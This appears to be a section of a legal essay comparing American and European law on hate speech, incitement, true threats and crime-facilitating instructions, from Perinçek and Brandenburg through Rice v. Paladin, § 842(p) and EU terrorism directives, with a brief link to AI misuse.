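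The European Court of Human Rights decided *Perinçek v. Switzerland* (2015) on the context of the speech. Doğu Perinçek, a Turkish politician, had told Swiss audiences that the Armenian genocide was "an international lie," and a Swiss court convicted him of racial discrimination. The European Court ruled for him by ten votes to seven. It found that he had not called for hatred of Armenians and that Switzerland had no particular tensions over the subject. It also considered the time that had passed since 1915.

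### Article 17 and responsibility for other people's words

The Convention's more drastic tool is Article 17, the abuse-of-rights clause, which denies protection to acts "aimed at the destruction" of the rights the Convention guarantees. The European Court of Human Rights' *ECtHR Factsheet on Hate Speech* (2023) distinguishes excluding speech from protection under Article 17 from restricting it under the second paragraph of Article 10. When the Court excludes speech, it does not weigh the speech against the penalty. In *Norwood v. United Kingdom* (2004), it used Article 17 against a man who had displayed in his window a poster showing the burning Twin Towers and the words "Islam out of Britain." It has also used the clause against Holocaust deniers.

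Article 17 could strip away much of the protection Article 10 gives to speech if judges applied it to everything they found hateful. In *Perinçek* the Court said that it should use Article 17 only in extreme cases, where the speaker's aim is immediately clear. It therefore did not apply Article 17 in *Lilliendahl* and assessed the Icelandic fine under Article 10 in the ordinary way, though the applicant still lost.

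French courts fined Julien Sanchez, a National Front candidate in Nîmes, €3,000 for leaving up hateful comments that two other people had posted on his public Facebook wall. The comments associated local Muslims with drug dealing and prostitution, and Sanchez had responded only by asking users to watch what they posted. In *Sanchez v. France* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights upheld the fine by thirteen votes to four, because a politician who opens his wall to the public during an election has some duty to monitor it. In January 2025 it ruled the other way in *Alexandru Pătraşcu v. Romania*, where a man had to pay damages partly for other people's comments on his Facebook page, because Romanian law had not made that liability foreseeable.

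On the same day, in *Minasyan and Others v. Armenia*, the Court held that Armenia had failed to protect people from hate speech and discrimination. An Armenian newspaper had published a "blacklist" of people it accused of serving a homosexual lobby, with links to their Facebook profiles, and urged readers to shun them and employers not to hire them. Armenian courts treated the article as protected opinion. Alkiviadou, writing on Strasbourg Observers, describes the judgment as part of a growing body of duties on states. The newspaper article looks like a clear example of what worries Waldron, because it named people and asked the public to stop treating them as equals.

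### Grading the response

The European Union's Framework Decision 2008/913/JHA requires member states to criminalize public incitement to violence or hatred against people defined by race, color, religion, descent, or national or ethnic origin. They must also criminalize publicly condoning, denying or grossly trivializing genocide in a way likely to incite such violence or hatred. The maximum sentence must be at least one to three years in prison. States may choose to punish only conduct that is threatening, abusive or insulting, or likely to disturb public order. The decision does not cover hatred based on sex, disability or sexual orientation, though national laws often do.

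The Council of Europe's *Combating Hate Speech* (2022), which reproduces Recommendation CM/Rec(2022)16, is broader but does not bind anyone. An earlier definition from 1997, which *The Fight Against Digital Hate Speech* quotes, was about spreading or justifying racial hatred and other hatred based on intolerance. The new one includes speech that merely "denigrates" people for a trait such as age, disability or sexual orientation. A definition this wide would be alarming if everything in it were a crime, so the Recommendation asks states to separate three levels:

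| Level | Examples | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal | Incitement to genocide, racist threats, public incitement to hatred | Prosecution, as a last resort |
| Civil or administrative | Hate speech too mild for criminal liability | Damages, antidiscrimination law |
| Harmful but lawful | Offensive speech that the Convention protects | Counter-speech, education, dialogue |

### The Rabat factors

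Many lawyers use the *Rabat Plan of Action* (2013), from the United Nations human rights office (OHCHR), to decide when hatred becomes a crime. It interprets a treaty article that requires states to prohibit advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that amounts to incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence. The United States ratified the treaty with a reservation to that article. The plan names six factors, and a statement must satisfy all six to be a criminal offense, according to the UN summary *Threshold test* (2022).

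Suppose arsonists have just burned two shops belonging to a minority that is suing to recover ancestral land. The same week, a retired judge publishes an essay in a law journal arguing that the courts should reject the claim. The town's mayor tells a rally of 3,000 people that the minority are vermin and that the town should clear them out tonight.

| Factor | The judge's essay | The mayor's speech |
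|---|---|---|
| Context | Met: tension is high | Met: tension is high |
| Speaker's position | Partly met: respected, but retired | Met: holds power locally |
| Intent | Not met: wants to win a legal argument | Met: wants the crowd to act |
| Content and form | Not met: reasoned and civil | Met: dehumanizing, with a call to expel |
| Extent | Not met: a few hundred readers | Met: a large crowd |
| Likelihood of harm, including imminence | Not met: no one is likely to attack | Met: the crowd could act within hours |

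The speech meets the threshold, and the essay falls far below it. Yet the essay could eventually harm the minority more, because a court persuaded by it might take away their claim to the land. None of these rules is meant to prevent the harm of losing a legal argument.

The word "vermin" alone would not meet the test. If the mayor had used it in an email to a friend, it would be just as vile, but the email would not meet the extent and likelihood factors. A newspaper that printed his speech to report on it would lack the required intent. Media Defence's *Module 6*, a training guide for lawyers, explains that the test requires advocacy and incitement, not just distribution.

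The European Court's threshold is lower. Lilliendahl was an ordinary citizen commenting on a news story, and nothing suggests that anyone was about to attack gay Icelanders because of what he wrote. His comments would probably fail on at least the speaker and likelihood factors, so a court that required all six would not have convicted him.

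## Incitement and threats

Likelihood and imminence together are only one of the six Rabat factors. In American law, a prosecutor must prove both, along with intent, to convict someone of inciting a crime. The Supreme Court took fifty years to reach that rule, and in the meantime it upheld prison sentences for socialists and communists whose words were unlikely to lead to violence soon.

### From Schenck to Brandenburg

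During the First World War, Charles Schenck, general secretary of the Socialist Party in Philadelphia, helped mail 15,000 leaflets against the draft. They called conscription despotism and told readers "Do not submit to intimidation," but proposed peaceful steps, such as a petition to repeal the law. A jury convicted him of conspiring to obstruct recruitment, and the Supreme Court upheld the conviction in *Schenck v. United States* (1919). Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that the question was whether the words created "a clear and present danger" of an evil that Congress may prevent. He admitted that the same leaflet would have been lawful in peacetime.

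Holmes had made the circumstances of speech decisive, not just its wording, but he applied his test loosely. He reasoned that Schenck must have wanted the leaflets to have some effect, and that their only possible effect on men facing the draft was to make them obstruct it. By that reasoning, almost any forceful criticism of the draft in wartime would be a clear and present danger.

He soon became stricter, writing in a dissent later in 1919 that Congress "cannot forbid all effort to change the mind of the country." The Court's majority was slower to change. In *Dennis v. United States* (1951) it upheld the convictions of Communist Party leaders for conspiring to teach the overthrow of the government. It weighed "the gravity of the 'evil,' discounted by its improbability," which amounts to multiplying how bad the harm would be by how likely it is. Under this formula, a revolution is so grave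 that even a remote chance of one could justify prison, so the danger no longer had to be clear or present.

The modern rule comes from a case about the Ku Klux Klan. Clarence Brandenburg, a Klan leader in Ohio, invited a Cincinnati television reporter to film a rally on a farm. The film showed twelve hooded figures, some of them armed, burning a cross. Brandenburg said that if the government went on suppressing white people, "there might have to be some revengeance taken." An Ohio court sentenced him to between one and ten years in prison under a 1919 law against advocating crime as a means of political reform. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the Supreme Court reversed the conviction and held that a state may punish advocacy of lawbreaking only when three elements are present:

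1. Intent: the speaker directs the words toward producing lawless action.
2. Imminence: the action would follow at once, or very soon.
3. Likelihood: the words are likely to produce it.

The Court did not say how soon counts as imminent or how probable counts as likely. It also did not apply the elements one at a time to Brandenburg's speech, because the Ohio law was invalid for covering advocacy of every kind. Two later cases made the elements more specific.

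### Hess and Claiborne Hardware

In May 1970, a sheriff had just cleared antiwar demonstrators off a street at Indiana University when Gregory Hess, standing near the curb, said loudly either "We'll take the fucking street later" or "We'll take the fucking street again." The sheriff arrested him for disorderly conduct. Indiana's courts found that he had meant to set off more lawbreaking and was likely to succeed.

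In *Hess v. Indiana* (1973), the Supreme Court found that none of the three elements was met. Two witnesses had testified that Hess did not seem to be addressing anyone in particular, so the Court would not infer that he was urging anyone to act. "Later" meant at worst "some indefinite future time," which is not imminent. And the Court saw no evidence that the remark was likely to make the crowd do anything. Justice William Rehnquist, dissenting with two colleagues, replied that Hess was facing a crowd that had only just left the street, and that he might have been telling them to go straight back. He added that the trial judge did not have to believe the two witnesses. The justices split six to three over one short sentence, although Rehnquist did not dispute the *Brandenburg* test itself.

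Charles Evers, the speaker in *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware Co.* (1982), used much more menacing language. In 1966 Black residents of Port Gibson, Mississippi, began boycotting white merchants to demand desegregated schools, places on juries and an end to police abuse. Evers, field secretary of the civil rights organization NAACP, helped lead the boycott. According to the sheriff, he told a meeting that any "uncle toms" who broke the boycott would "have their necks broken" by their own people. In 1969, days after police killed a young Black man, he told another crowd that if anyone went into the racist stores, "we're gonna break your damn neck." Mississippi's courts held Evers, the NAACP and many others liable for the merchants' lost earnings over seven years.

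Attackers did target some people who ignored the boycott, firing shots at two houses, throwing a brick through a windshield and damaging a flower garden. The Supreme Court nevertheless ruled for Evers. With one possible exception, the violence of 1966 came weeks or months after his speech that year, and the trial judge found no violence after his 1969 speeches. If violence had followed promptly, the Court said, it would have faced "a substantial question" about his liability. He would also have been liable if he had authorized particular attacks, but apart from the speeches there was no evidence that he had.

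The justices could judge the imminence and likelihood of violence partly by what had happened after Evers spoke. A police officer who heard him in April 1969, in a town close to a riot, could not do that and would have had good reason to worry. The Court also accepted that Evers might have meant to frighten people into obeying the boycott, whether or not he wanted anyone attacked, and the law on threats mainly addresses that kind of fear.

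### Threats

Unlike someone inciting a crime, a person who makes a threat says he will commit violence himself, and the harm begins when the victim learns of the threat. In *Virginia v. Black* (2003), the Supreme Court gave three reasons for punishing true threats: to protect people from the fear of violence, from the disruption that fear causes, and from the chance that the violence will happen. Only the third depends on what the speaker does next, so a speaker can be guilty even if he never meant to carry out the threat.

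The case arose from two incidents. Barry Black had led a Klan rally at which a cross was burned in a field with the landowner's permission, and Richard Elliott and Jonathan O'Mara had tried to burn one in the yard of Elliott's Black neighbor. The Court held that a state may ban cross burning done to intimidate. Virginia's law, unlike the St. Paul ordinance in *R.A.V.*, applied whatever the victim's race, politics or union membership. But it also let juries treat the burning itself as enough evidence of an intent to intimidate, and seven justices found that unconstitutional. Someone who burns a cross may intend to threaten a neighbor, or may be expressing an ideology at a rally, however hateful. Black's conviction was therefore invalid, while the other two cases went back to Virginia's courts.

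Context also separates threats from exaggeration. At a rally in Washington during the Vietnam War, 18-year-old Robert Watts said that if the army ever made him carry a rifle, the first man he wanted in his sights was President Lyndon Johnson. Many of his listeners laughed. The Supreme Court reversed his conviction in *Watts v. United States* (1969), calling the remark "political hyperbole." The First Amendment Encyclopedia lists three factors that courts have since drawn from the case: the context, whether the supposed threat was conditional, and how listeners reacted.

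A threat can harm someone even if no attack follows. Over two years, Billy Counterman sent hundreds of Facebook messages to Coles Whalen, a Colorado singer he did not know, and he opened new accounts when she blocked him. Some messages suggested that he had seen her in person, and one told her to die. Howe (2023) reports in *Justices throw out Colorado man's stalking conviction in First Amendment dispute* that Whalen canceled appearances, started carrying a gun and eventually left the state.

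Many of the messages would have seemed harmless on their own. One read "Staying in cyber life is going to kill you," and Chief Justice John Roberts joked at the hearing that he couldn't promise he had never said it. It was frightening because it came from a stranger who would not go away.

In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the Supreme Court threw out Counterman's conviction 7–2 because it rested on how a reasonable person would understand his messages, with no proof of his own state of mind. Prosecutors must show that he was at least reckless, meaning that he knew others could take his words as threats of violence and sent them anyway. Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion argued that a purely objective standard would deter people from saying harmless things that others might misunderstand. Justice Amy Coney Barrett replied in dissent that the harm a threat causes does not depend on what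 the sender was thinking.

Barrett is right about the injury. Kagan's rule is meant to protect other speakers, like Watts, but it also makes some frightening people harder to convict. Recklessness is still easier to prove than the intent that *Brandenburg* requires. Kagan justified the difference by pointing out that incitement is much closer to ordinary political protest. Justice Sonia Sotomayor thought the Court should not have set a general rule for threats in this case, since the charge was stalking and repeated unwanted contact can do harm whatever the content of the messages.

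### European law without imminence

Besides their laws on incitement to hatred, European states have laws against incitement to violence and praise for terrorism. When someone challenges a conviction under those laws, the European Court of Human Rights considers the context, the speaker and the statement's possible effect. It doesn't require the state to show that violence was about to happen.

*Zana v. Turkey* (1997) concerned remarks by Mehdi Zana, a former mayor of Diyarbakır. He told journalists that he supported the "national liberation movement" of the PKK, the Kurdish armed group, but did not favor massacres. He added that anyone can make mistakes and that the PKK killed women and children by mistake. A major national newspaper printed his remarks while the PKK was murdering civilians in the region. The Court found no violation of his freedom of expression, because support from someone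 of his standing was likely to worsen an "already explosive situation." Under *Brandenburg* he would surely have won, since he had not urged anyone to act.

The Court went further in *Sürek v. Turkey (No. 1)* (1999), where the applicant had not written the offending words. Kamil Tekin Sürek was the main shareholder in a company whose weekly review printed readers' letters attacking the Turkish army's conduct in the same conflict. The Court described the letters as "an appeal to bloody revenge." One letter named individuals, exposing them to possible attack. The Court held that Sürek had given the writers an outlet for stirring up violence and that Turkey could punish him for it.

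The weakest evidence of danger was in *Leroy v. France* (2008). On September 11, 2001, the cartoonist Denis Leroy drew the attack on the World Trade Center for a Basque weekly, which printed the cartoon two days later. Its caption parodied a Sony advertisement: "We have all dreamt of it... Hamas did it." A French court fined him €1,500 for complicity in condoning terrorism. Leroy said he had meant to illustrate the fall of American power, but the French courts treated his motives as irrelevant, and the European Court agreed. The Court upheld the fine because of the caption's approving tone, the timing, the modest penalty and the cartoon's "plausible" effect on public order in a region with its own terrorist group, ETA (Voorhoof, 2009, *European Court of Human Rights*).

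As evidence of that effect, the Court cited the response to the cartoon in the weekly's next issue, which printed letters and emails from readers, a statement of support from the staff, and an explanation by Leroy. The staff wrote that the caption had upset and even shocked some readers. Their reaction is good evidence of offense but little evidence that the cartoon made anyone more likely to plant a bomb. The Court also held that the cartoon harmed the victims' dignity, which may better explain the result. A company that treats complaints about a post as proof that it is dangerous would make the same mistake.

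The European Union has since written its own rule, Article 5 of Directive (EU) 2017/541, which requires member states to criminalize public provocation to commit a terrorist offense. To be guilty, a person must distribute a message to the public with the intent to incite a terrorist offense. The message must advocate terrorism directly or indirectly, for example by glorifying terrorist acts, and it must cause a danger that someone may commit a terrorist offense. The terrorist offense need not take place, and the danger need not be imminent. Article 5 closely follows a 2005 Council of Europe treaty. The treaty's explanatory report, quoted in the *Leroy* judgment, advises courts to consider who wrote the message, who received it, and whether the risk is significant and credible.

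Glorification alone is not enough under Article 5 of the Directive. A court that ignored the speaker's intentions, as the French courts did in *Leroy*, would be misapplying it. But the Directive sets only minimum rules, so a state may keep a broader offense as long as it respects freedom of expression.

In *Erkizia Almandoz v. Spain* (2021), the European Court found that Spain had violated Article 10 by punishing a Basque separatist for a speech. In 2008 Tasio Erkizia, a well-known figure in the movement, was the main speaker at a village ceremony for an ETA member whom a far-right group had killed thirty years earlier. He called for reflection on the path that would "hurt the State most" and lead to "a new democratic scenario," and ended by shouting "Long live Argala," using the dead man's alias. Spain sentenced him to a year in prison and barred him from public office for seven years. The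 Court accepted that the political climate was tense and ETA still active, but held that the speech as a whole recommended a democratic path and did not call for violence, even indirectly.

Leroy's cartoon does not seem to have been more dangerous than Erkizia's speech. Erkizia was praising an ETA member to an audience of separatists while ETA was still killing people, whereas Leroy's newspaper had commented on an attack on another continent. Erkizia's year in prison did need more justification than Leroy's fine, but the Court seems to have decided both cases mainly on what it took the words to mean, and much less on what they were likely to cause.

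### Three short texts

Courts would treat a slogan painted on a wall, a message posted during a riot, and a villain's speech in a novel very differently, even if all three mentioned or implied violence.

| Text | Under *Brandenburg* | Under the European cases |
|---|---|---|
| Slogan: "One day we'll burn the ministry down" | Protected, because nothing is imminent | Depends on the context |
| Post: "Justice ministry, side door, 9 tonight. Bring gasoline" | Punishable if readers are likely to act | Punishable |
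| Villain: "Kill every judge in the city before dawn" | Protected, because the author is not urging readers to kill | Almost certainly protected |

The slogan's "one day" is even vaguer than Hess's "later," so an American prosecutor could prosecute the writer for the vandalism but not for the message. A European court would probably regard the slogan as hyperbole if there had been no recent unrest. If arsonists had burned two ministries that week and the writer was a popular politician, the state would have a good argument under *Zana* for punishing him. To convict him under Article 5, prosecutors would still have to prove that he meant to incite a terrorist offense.

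The post is by far the most dangerous of the three because it tells people where to go, when, and what to bring, though it contains no insult and doesn't use the word "burn." Its author plainly wants something to happen within hours. How likely that is depends on who reads the post. A prosecutor would have a strong case if the account had thousands of followers among the rioters, but a weak one if it had a dozen, all of them abroad. Even then, the author might be guilty of the separate offense of soliciting a crime.

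The villain's words are the most violent, and within the story his followers may well obey them. But they are not addressed to the novel's readers, who know that the judges are imaginary. The European Court examines restrictions on art with particular care, though artistic form doesn't guarantee protection, as *Leroy* shows. In *Karataş v. Turkey* (1999), it found that Turkey had violated a poet's freedom of expression by convicting him over verses that seemed to call for armed struggle, partly because poetry reaches few people. The answer could change if the villain recited a real judge's name and home address. A filter that ranked the three texts by violent wording would put the novel first and might let the post through.

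### Does imminence suit the internet?

A common objection to *Brandenburg* is that it fits a speaker in front of an angry crowd but not online radicalization, in which people gradually come to accept political violence through what they read and watch. A man might watch videos for two years before he attacks anyone. No single video comes just before the attack, so none meets the imminence requirement, even if together they caused it. A large audience makes the problem worse. To use invented figures, if ten million people watch a video calling for murder and it persuades one in a million of them, about ten will commit murder. The harm is very likely, but because nobody can say when it will happen, American law would protect the video.

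This objection is slightly wrong about the history, because *Brandenburg* did not involve a street crowd. Only Klansmen and a news crew attended the rally, and everyone else saw it later on local and national television. The justices knew that a broadcast could reach people they would never hear about, and they required imminence anyway.

The Court had good reasons to require imminence in *Brandenburg*. When violence is not imminent, other people have time to answer the speaker and the police have time to act. Political movements, including peaceful ones, also grow through slow persuasion. Holmes wrote in a 1925 dissent that "every idea is an incitement," since anyone who believes an idea may act on it. Without an imminence requirement, judges have to guess which ideas will eventually lead someone to violence, and such guesses have a poor record. Justice William O. Douglas, concurring in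 *Brandenburg*, reviewed the earlier cases and concluded that the threats in them had been "often loud but always puny." *Zana* and *Leroy* raise a similar concern about Europe, where judges can uphold a conviction on a loose prediction.

The reply is weaker when it depends on counter-speech, because a lonely teenager in a closed chat group may never see an answer to what he is reading, and the police may not know that the group exists. Even so, the imminence requirement does not protect everything said in the group. A member who threatens a teacher has made a true threat, and one who asks the teenager to kill her has solicited murder, even if the killing is meant to happen much later.

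The imminence requirement is hardest to defend when the speaker is training people instead of persuading them. In *Stewart v. McCoy* (2002), a lower court had relied on *Brandenburg* to overturn the conviction of a man who advised street gang members on how to organize. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote separately that the imminence requirement makes sense for mere advocacy but not necessarily for speech that teaches. He thought that long-range criminal planning can be very dangerous and that the Court had not yet decided how far the First Amendment protects instructions for it.

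## Instructions that help someone commit a crime

The Supreme Court has never settled how far the First Amendment protects people who teach others to commit crimes, a question Justice Stevens left open in *Stewart v. McCoy*. A federal appeals court had faced it five years before that case, in a lawsuit over a murder manual. Such a manual is crime-facilitating speech, meaning information that helps someone commit a crime, whatever the speaker's purpose or tone. This is the legal category closest to AI misuse, because a person who asks a chatbot for help with a weapon has often already decided to act and only wants to know how.

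### Rice v. Paladin Enterprises

In January 1992 James Perry, a street preacher from Detroit, ordered two books from Paladin Press, a mail-order publisher in Colorado. One was *Hit Man: A Technical Manual for Independent Contractors*, 130 pages of instructions on contract killing, and the other was about silencers. On March 3, 1993, he murdered Mildred Horn, her eight-year-old son Trevor, who was quadriplegic, and Trevor's nurse, Janice Saunders, at the Horns' home in Maryland. Mildred's former husband, Lawrence Horn, had hired him, and stood to inherit about $2 million that Trevor had received in settlement for his injuries. Perry had never killed anyone before, and he followed at least 20 of the instructions in *Hit Man* (McHugh 2026, *When The AI Says To Kill*). Horn received a life sentence, and Perry received a death sentence that later became life without parole.

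The victims' families sued Paladin for aiding and abetting the murders. Paladin wanted a judge to throw the case out on First Amendment grounds before any trial, and to get that ruling it conceded almost everything else. For the purposes of that motion only, it stipulated that:

- it had marketed its books to attract and assist criminals who wanted instructions;
- it had known and intended that criminals would use the books, "upon receipt," to plan and carry out murder for hire;
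- by selling the books to Perry, it had assisted him in these murders.

The families conceded in turn that Paladin also sold to crime writers, police officers, criminologists and people who only fantasize about crime. Both sides agreed that Paladin had known nothing about Perry's plans.

Paladin's strategy worked at first. The trial judge applied *Brandenburg*, which protects advocacy of crime unless the speaker intends imminent lawbreaking and is likely to cause it. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia, he dismissed the suit because he thought the book "merely advocates or teaches murder" without inciting it.

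Three appeals judges unanimously reversed him. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises, Inc.*, Judge J. Michael Luttig (1997) wrote that the trial judge had misread *Brandenburg* by dropping the word "abstract" from a key phrase. *Brandenburg* protects "mere abstract teaching" that violence is morally right or necessary, which is different from teaching someone the techniques of murder. Luttig added that people commit many ordinary crimes by speaking, including blackmail, perjury and conspiracy. If *Brandenburg* covered all of them, prosecutors would have to prove imminence in every such case, and no court had read the decision that way.

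Luttig's opinion did consider the book's tone. *Hit Man* urges its readers on and tells them they will feel no guilt, and Luttig treated this as evidence that Paladin meant to help killers. He also thought a jury could find that the book had encouraged Perry. But the families complained mainly about the instructions, which would presumably have helped Perry almost as much if they had been written in a drier tone.

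The ruling only allowed the case to go to trial. In 1999, shortly before the trial was due to start, Paladin settled for an undisclosed sum in the millions and stopped selling the book, so no jury decided whether Paladin was liable.

### How far the stipulations limit the case

Luttig relied heavily on the publisher's admission that it intended to help murderers, which few publishers will ever make. He called the case "unique in the law." He wrote that a news report, however explicit, could never make a reporter liable for aiding and abetting. He also thought that suits over copycat crimes, or over manuals for activities that are sometimes lawful, would nearly always fail for lack of intent.

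Luttig also held that a jury could have found the necessary intent without the stipulations, from the book's stated purpose, its promotion of murder, its marketing, and its lack of any other genuine use. In its catalogue, for example, the publisher promised to teach readers how to get away with the job, then added "For academic study only!" So a publisher that conceded nothing could still face trial over a similar book.

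The claim that the book had no other use is doubtful. Paladin had sold about 13,000 copies, and most of the buyers can't have been contract killers. In *Crime-Facilitating Speech* (2005), Eugene Volokh argues that most readers of such books are curious or want a vicarious thrill. He also doubts that Paladin intended to help anyone commit murder. It wanted to make money, and would probably have preferred that no reader act on the book, since a murder could get it into legal trouble.

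Other courts have disagreed about whether to protect instructions. Several federal appeals courts have refused to protect people who intentionally helped others evade taxes or make drugs. But two appeals decisions applied *Brandenburg* and protected speakers who gave advice, one on tax evasion and the other on running a gang. In *Stewart v. McCoy*, the Supreme Court declined to review the gang decision.

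### Speech as part of a crime

Luttig relied on an older case in which union ice peddlers in Kansas City, Missouri, picketed a wholesaler to make it stop selling to nonunion peddlers. Stopping those sales would have broken the state's law against restraint of trade. The picketing was peaceful, but the Supreme Court upheld an injunction against it, as the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Giboney v. Empire Storage and Ice Co. (1949)* explains. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the First Amendment does not protect speech that is an integral part of a crime. The Court did not cite the case between 1991 and 2005 but revived it in 2006, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 'speech integral to criminal conduct' exception*.

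The First Amendment exception for speech that is part of a crime is easy to read too broadly. If Congress made it a crime to describe how a bomb works, every such description would be part of a crime, and the First Amendment would protect none of them. The exception makes sense only when the words contribute to another crime, such as a bombing.

In *United States v. Progressive* (1979), the government tried to block a magazine article without claiming that anyone meant to commit a crime. *The Progressive*, a left-wing magazine, planned to print an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had pieced it together from public sources and interviews, and wanted to show that official secrecy was stifling debate about nuclear weapons. A federal judge in Wisconsin barred publication. He accepted that wrongly barring the article would seriously infringe the magazine's First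 Amendment rights, but thought that wrongly allowing it might contribute to a nuclear war. The government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper printed similar information, and the magazine published the article.

The judge's reasoning resembles the *Dennis* formula, in which a grave enough harm can justify a restriction even if the harm is improbable. Volokh doubts that the article was very dangerous, because only an advanced country has the industry to build a hydrogen bomb, and such a country probably has scientists who could work out the design themselves.

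Congress wrote a narrower rule for explosives in 1999. After the Oklahoma City bombing, two senators had proposed punishing people who teach bomb-making, but concern about the First Amendment helped delay the bill, and it took three Congresses to pass, as the Congressional Research Service recounts. The result, 18 U.S.C. § 842(p), covers instruction in making or using explosives, destructive devices and weapons of mass destruction. Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* (2003) explains that a prosecutor can prove either of two mental states:

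1. The speaker intends someone to use the information for a federal crime of violence. This can apply to a web page that anyone may read.
2. The speaker knows that the particular person receiving the information intends to use it for such a crime. The speaker need not want the crime to happen.

Sherman Austin, who ran an anarchist website, pleaded guilty under the first of these in 2002 over a guide that included bomb-making instructions. David Touretzky, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, then posted the guide on his own site. He described himself as a Republican with contempt for Austin's politics, and said he wanted the public to be able to judge the prosecution. He was apparently within the law because he did not intend anyone to build a bomb, although a bomb-maker could have learned just as much from his copy as from Austin's.

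Some instructions are for machines, such as the computer code for a 3D-printed gun that the company Defense Distributed posted in 2013. People downloaded it more than 100,000 times within days. New Jersey later ordered the company to stop supplying such code to the state's residents. McHugh reports that a federal appeals court ruled against the company in February 2026, rejecting "blanket protection" for code as speech. The court held that the company had not made its case, but did not hold that gun code could never have First Amendment protection.

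### Knowing and intending in the Supreme Court

The Supreme Court has dealt with three neighboring problems: teaching a terrorist group, encouraging illegal immigration, and hosting terrorists' posts.

*Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) is the harshest of these decisions. A human rights group wanted to teach the PKK, the Kurdish armed group that Mehdi Zana had supported, how to use international law to settle disputes peacefully. A federal statute forbids "material support" to designated foreign terrorist organizations, which includes training in a specific skill but not in general knowledge. The Court ruled 6–3 that the government could ban even this training. A person who provides such support is guilty if he knows that the group is on the government's list or engages in terrorism, even if he doesn't want to further its violence. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that peaceful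 help frees a group's resources for violence and makes it look legitimate. Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting, would have required the government to show that the teachers knew or intended that their help would further terrorism.

Roberts's argument would apply equally to bookkeeping lessons, so it is little help in deciding which information is dangerous. He also limited it, noting that the statute leaves people free to speak in favor of the PKK on their own initiative and that the Court was not suggesting Congress could pass a similar law about domestic groups.

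In *United States v. Hansen* (2023), prosecutors charged Helaman Hansen under a law against "encouraging or inducing" someone to enter or stay in the country illegally. He had taken nearly $2 million from immigrants by falsely promising that they could become citizens if American adults adopted them. Read literally, the law might also have covered a grandmother who tells her undocumented grandson that she hopes he'll stay. The Supreme Court upheld the law 7–2, ruling that the words had their traditional criminal-law meaning of soliciting or facilitating a crime. A prosecutor must therefore show that the defendant intended to bring about a particular illegal act.

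*Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023) was about money damages and did not involve the First Amendment. After an Islamic State gunman killed 39 people at an Istanbul nightclub, relatives of one victim sued Twitter, Facebook and Google for aiding and abetting the attack. They argued that the companies knew the group was recruiting on their platforms and did too little to stop it. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim. To aid and abet, a company must consciously and culpably take part in the wrongful act and help it succeed, and these companies had only given terrorists the same service they gave everyone else. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that the result might differ if a business sold unusually dangerous goods or served a terrorist group in an unusual way.

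Both § 842(p) and *Taamneh* treat knowledge about a particular person as much more serious than knowledge about customers in general. Every large bookseller knows that some of its customers are criminals, but it would be in a very different position if one of them said he planned to use the book to commit a crime.

### Volokh's objection to intent

Volokh calls most crime-facilitating speech dual-use, like guns and knives. A description of how burglars defeat a lock helps burglars, but it also helps householders choose a better lock and voters judge the police. The speaker usually can't tell which readers will misuse the information. Leaving out the details can also make a legitimate argument less convincing. If a critic of a government scheme to trace guns says criminals can easily defeat it, readers have little reason to believe her when the law forbids her to explain how.

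The obvious compromise is to punish only speakers who intend to help criminals, as the first branch of § 842(p) does. Volokh's objection begins with the reasons people have for publishing such material. In each of these cases the speaker may know that he is helping a criminal:

| Speaker's aim | Example | Intends the crime? |
|---|---|---|
| To bring about the crime | An activist posts sabotage advice for fellow activists | Yes |
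| To inform or entertain | A novelist describes a realistic murder | No |
| To make money | Paladin, in Volokh's view | No |
| To defy censors | A student copies a banned manual onto his own site | No |
| To oblige a friend | A retired burglar explains an alarm, while hoping his friend gives up | No |

Under an intent rule, the burglar would therefore go unpunished, although he knows what his friend will do with the advice. The rule would also do little to keep a manual out of circulation. After the lawsuit against Paladin, opponents of censorship put *Hit Man* online for free, and in 2005 Volokh found eight copies with a few searches.

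Intent is also hard to prove, and the best evidence of it is often a person's politics. Suppose a biochemist writes an article on how easily people can make an illegal drug. If she has also argued for legalizing the drug, a jury may decide that she wrote the article to help drug-makers. A colleague who supports the ban could publish the same article safely. Knowing this, the biochemist may keep quiet about either the chemistry or the law. Volokh thinks Luttig was wrong to assure journalists that they had nothing to fear, since a jury could draw the same inference about a reporter.

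Requiring that the harm be imminent would not help. That requirement suits speech that stirs people up, but someone who needs instructions is usually planning ahead, and a bomb recipe is at least as dangerous months before an attack as it is the day before.

Volokh would instead allow the law to punish speech that substantially helps criminals in three situations:

1. The speaker tells a few people who he knows are likely to use the information for a crime. Volokh is confident about this exception, which would cover the retired burglar.
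2. The information has almost no lawful use even when published to everyone, as with other people's passwords or Social Security numbers. He is less sure here, because courts might gradually widen the exception.
3. The information could contribute to extraordinary harm, such as a nuclear or biological attack that kills tens of thousands of people at once. He is tentative about this one too, since it would hamper legitimate research and require a lot of trust in the government.

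The word "substantially" excludes obvious advice, such as hiding the evidence. It also makes it relevant whether a criminal could easily find the information elsewhere, which is close to the idea of capability uplift.

*Hit Man* fits none of the three exceptions, so Volokh's rule would protect it. He accepts that protecting dual-use speech may lead to some deaths, and regards this as one of the harms that come with the First Amendment. That will be hard to accept for anyone who thinks of the Horn family. The gap between one murder and tens of thousands of deaths is also very wide, and a manual that helped someone kill two hundred people on an aircraft would apparently remain protected. But his first exception is persuasive, because it depends mainly on what the listener has revealed to the speaker, which a court can establish much more reliably than a publisher's purpose.

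### The European rules

European law punishes instruction more readily, and it also punishes people who receive it. Article 7 of Directive (EU) 2017/541 requires member states to criminalize instruction in making or using explosives, firearms, other weapons or hazardous substances, or in other specific methods, for the purpose of terrorism. The instructor must also know that the learner intends to use the skills for that purpose. Prosecutors must therefore prove both purpose and knowledge, whereas either is enough under § 842(p).

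Article 8 covers the learner, who must intend to commit a terrorist offense or contribute to one. According to the Directive's preamble, studying alone on the internet can count as receiving training, and a court may infer intent from the type of material and how often the person consulted it. Merely visiting a website or collecting material for research does not count.

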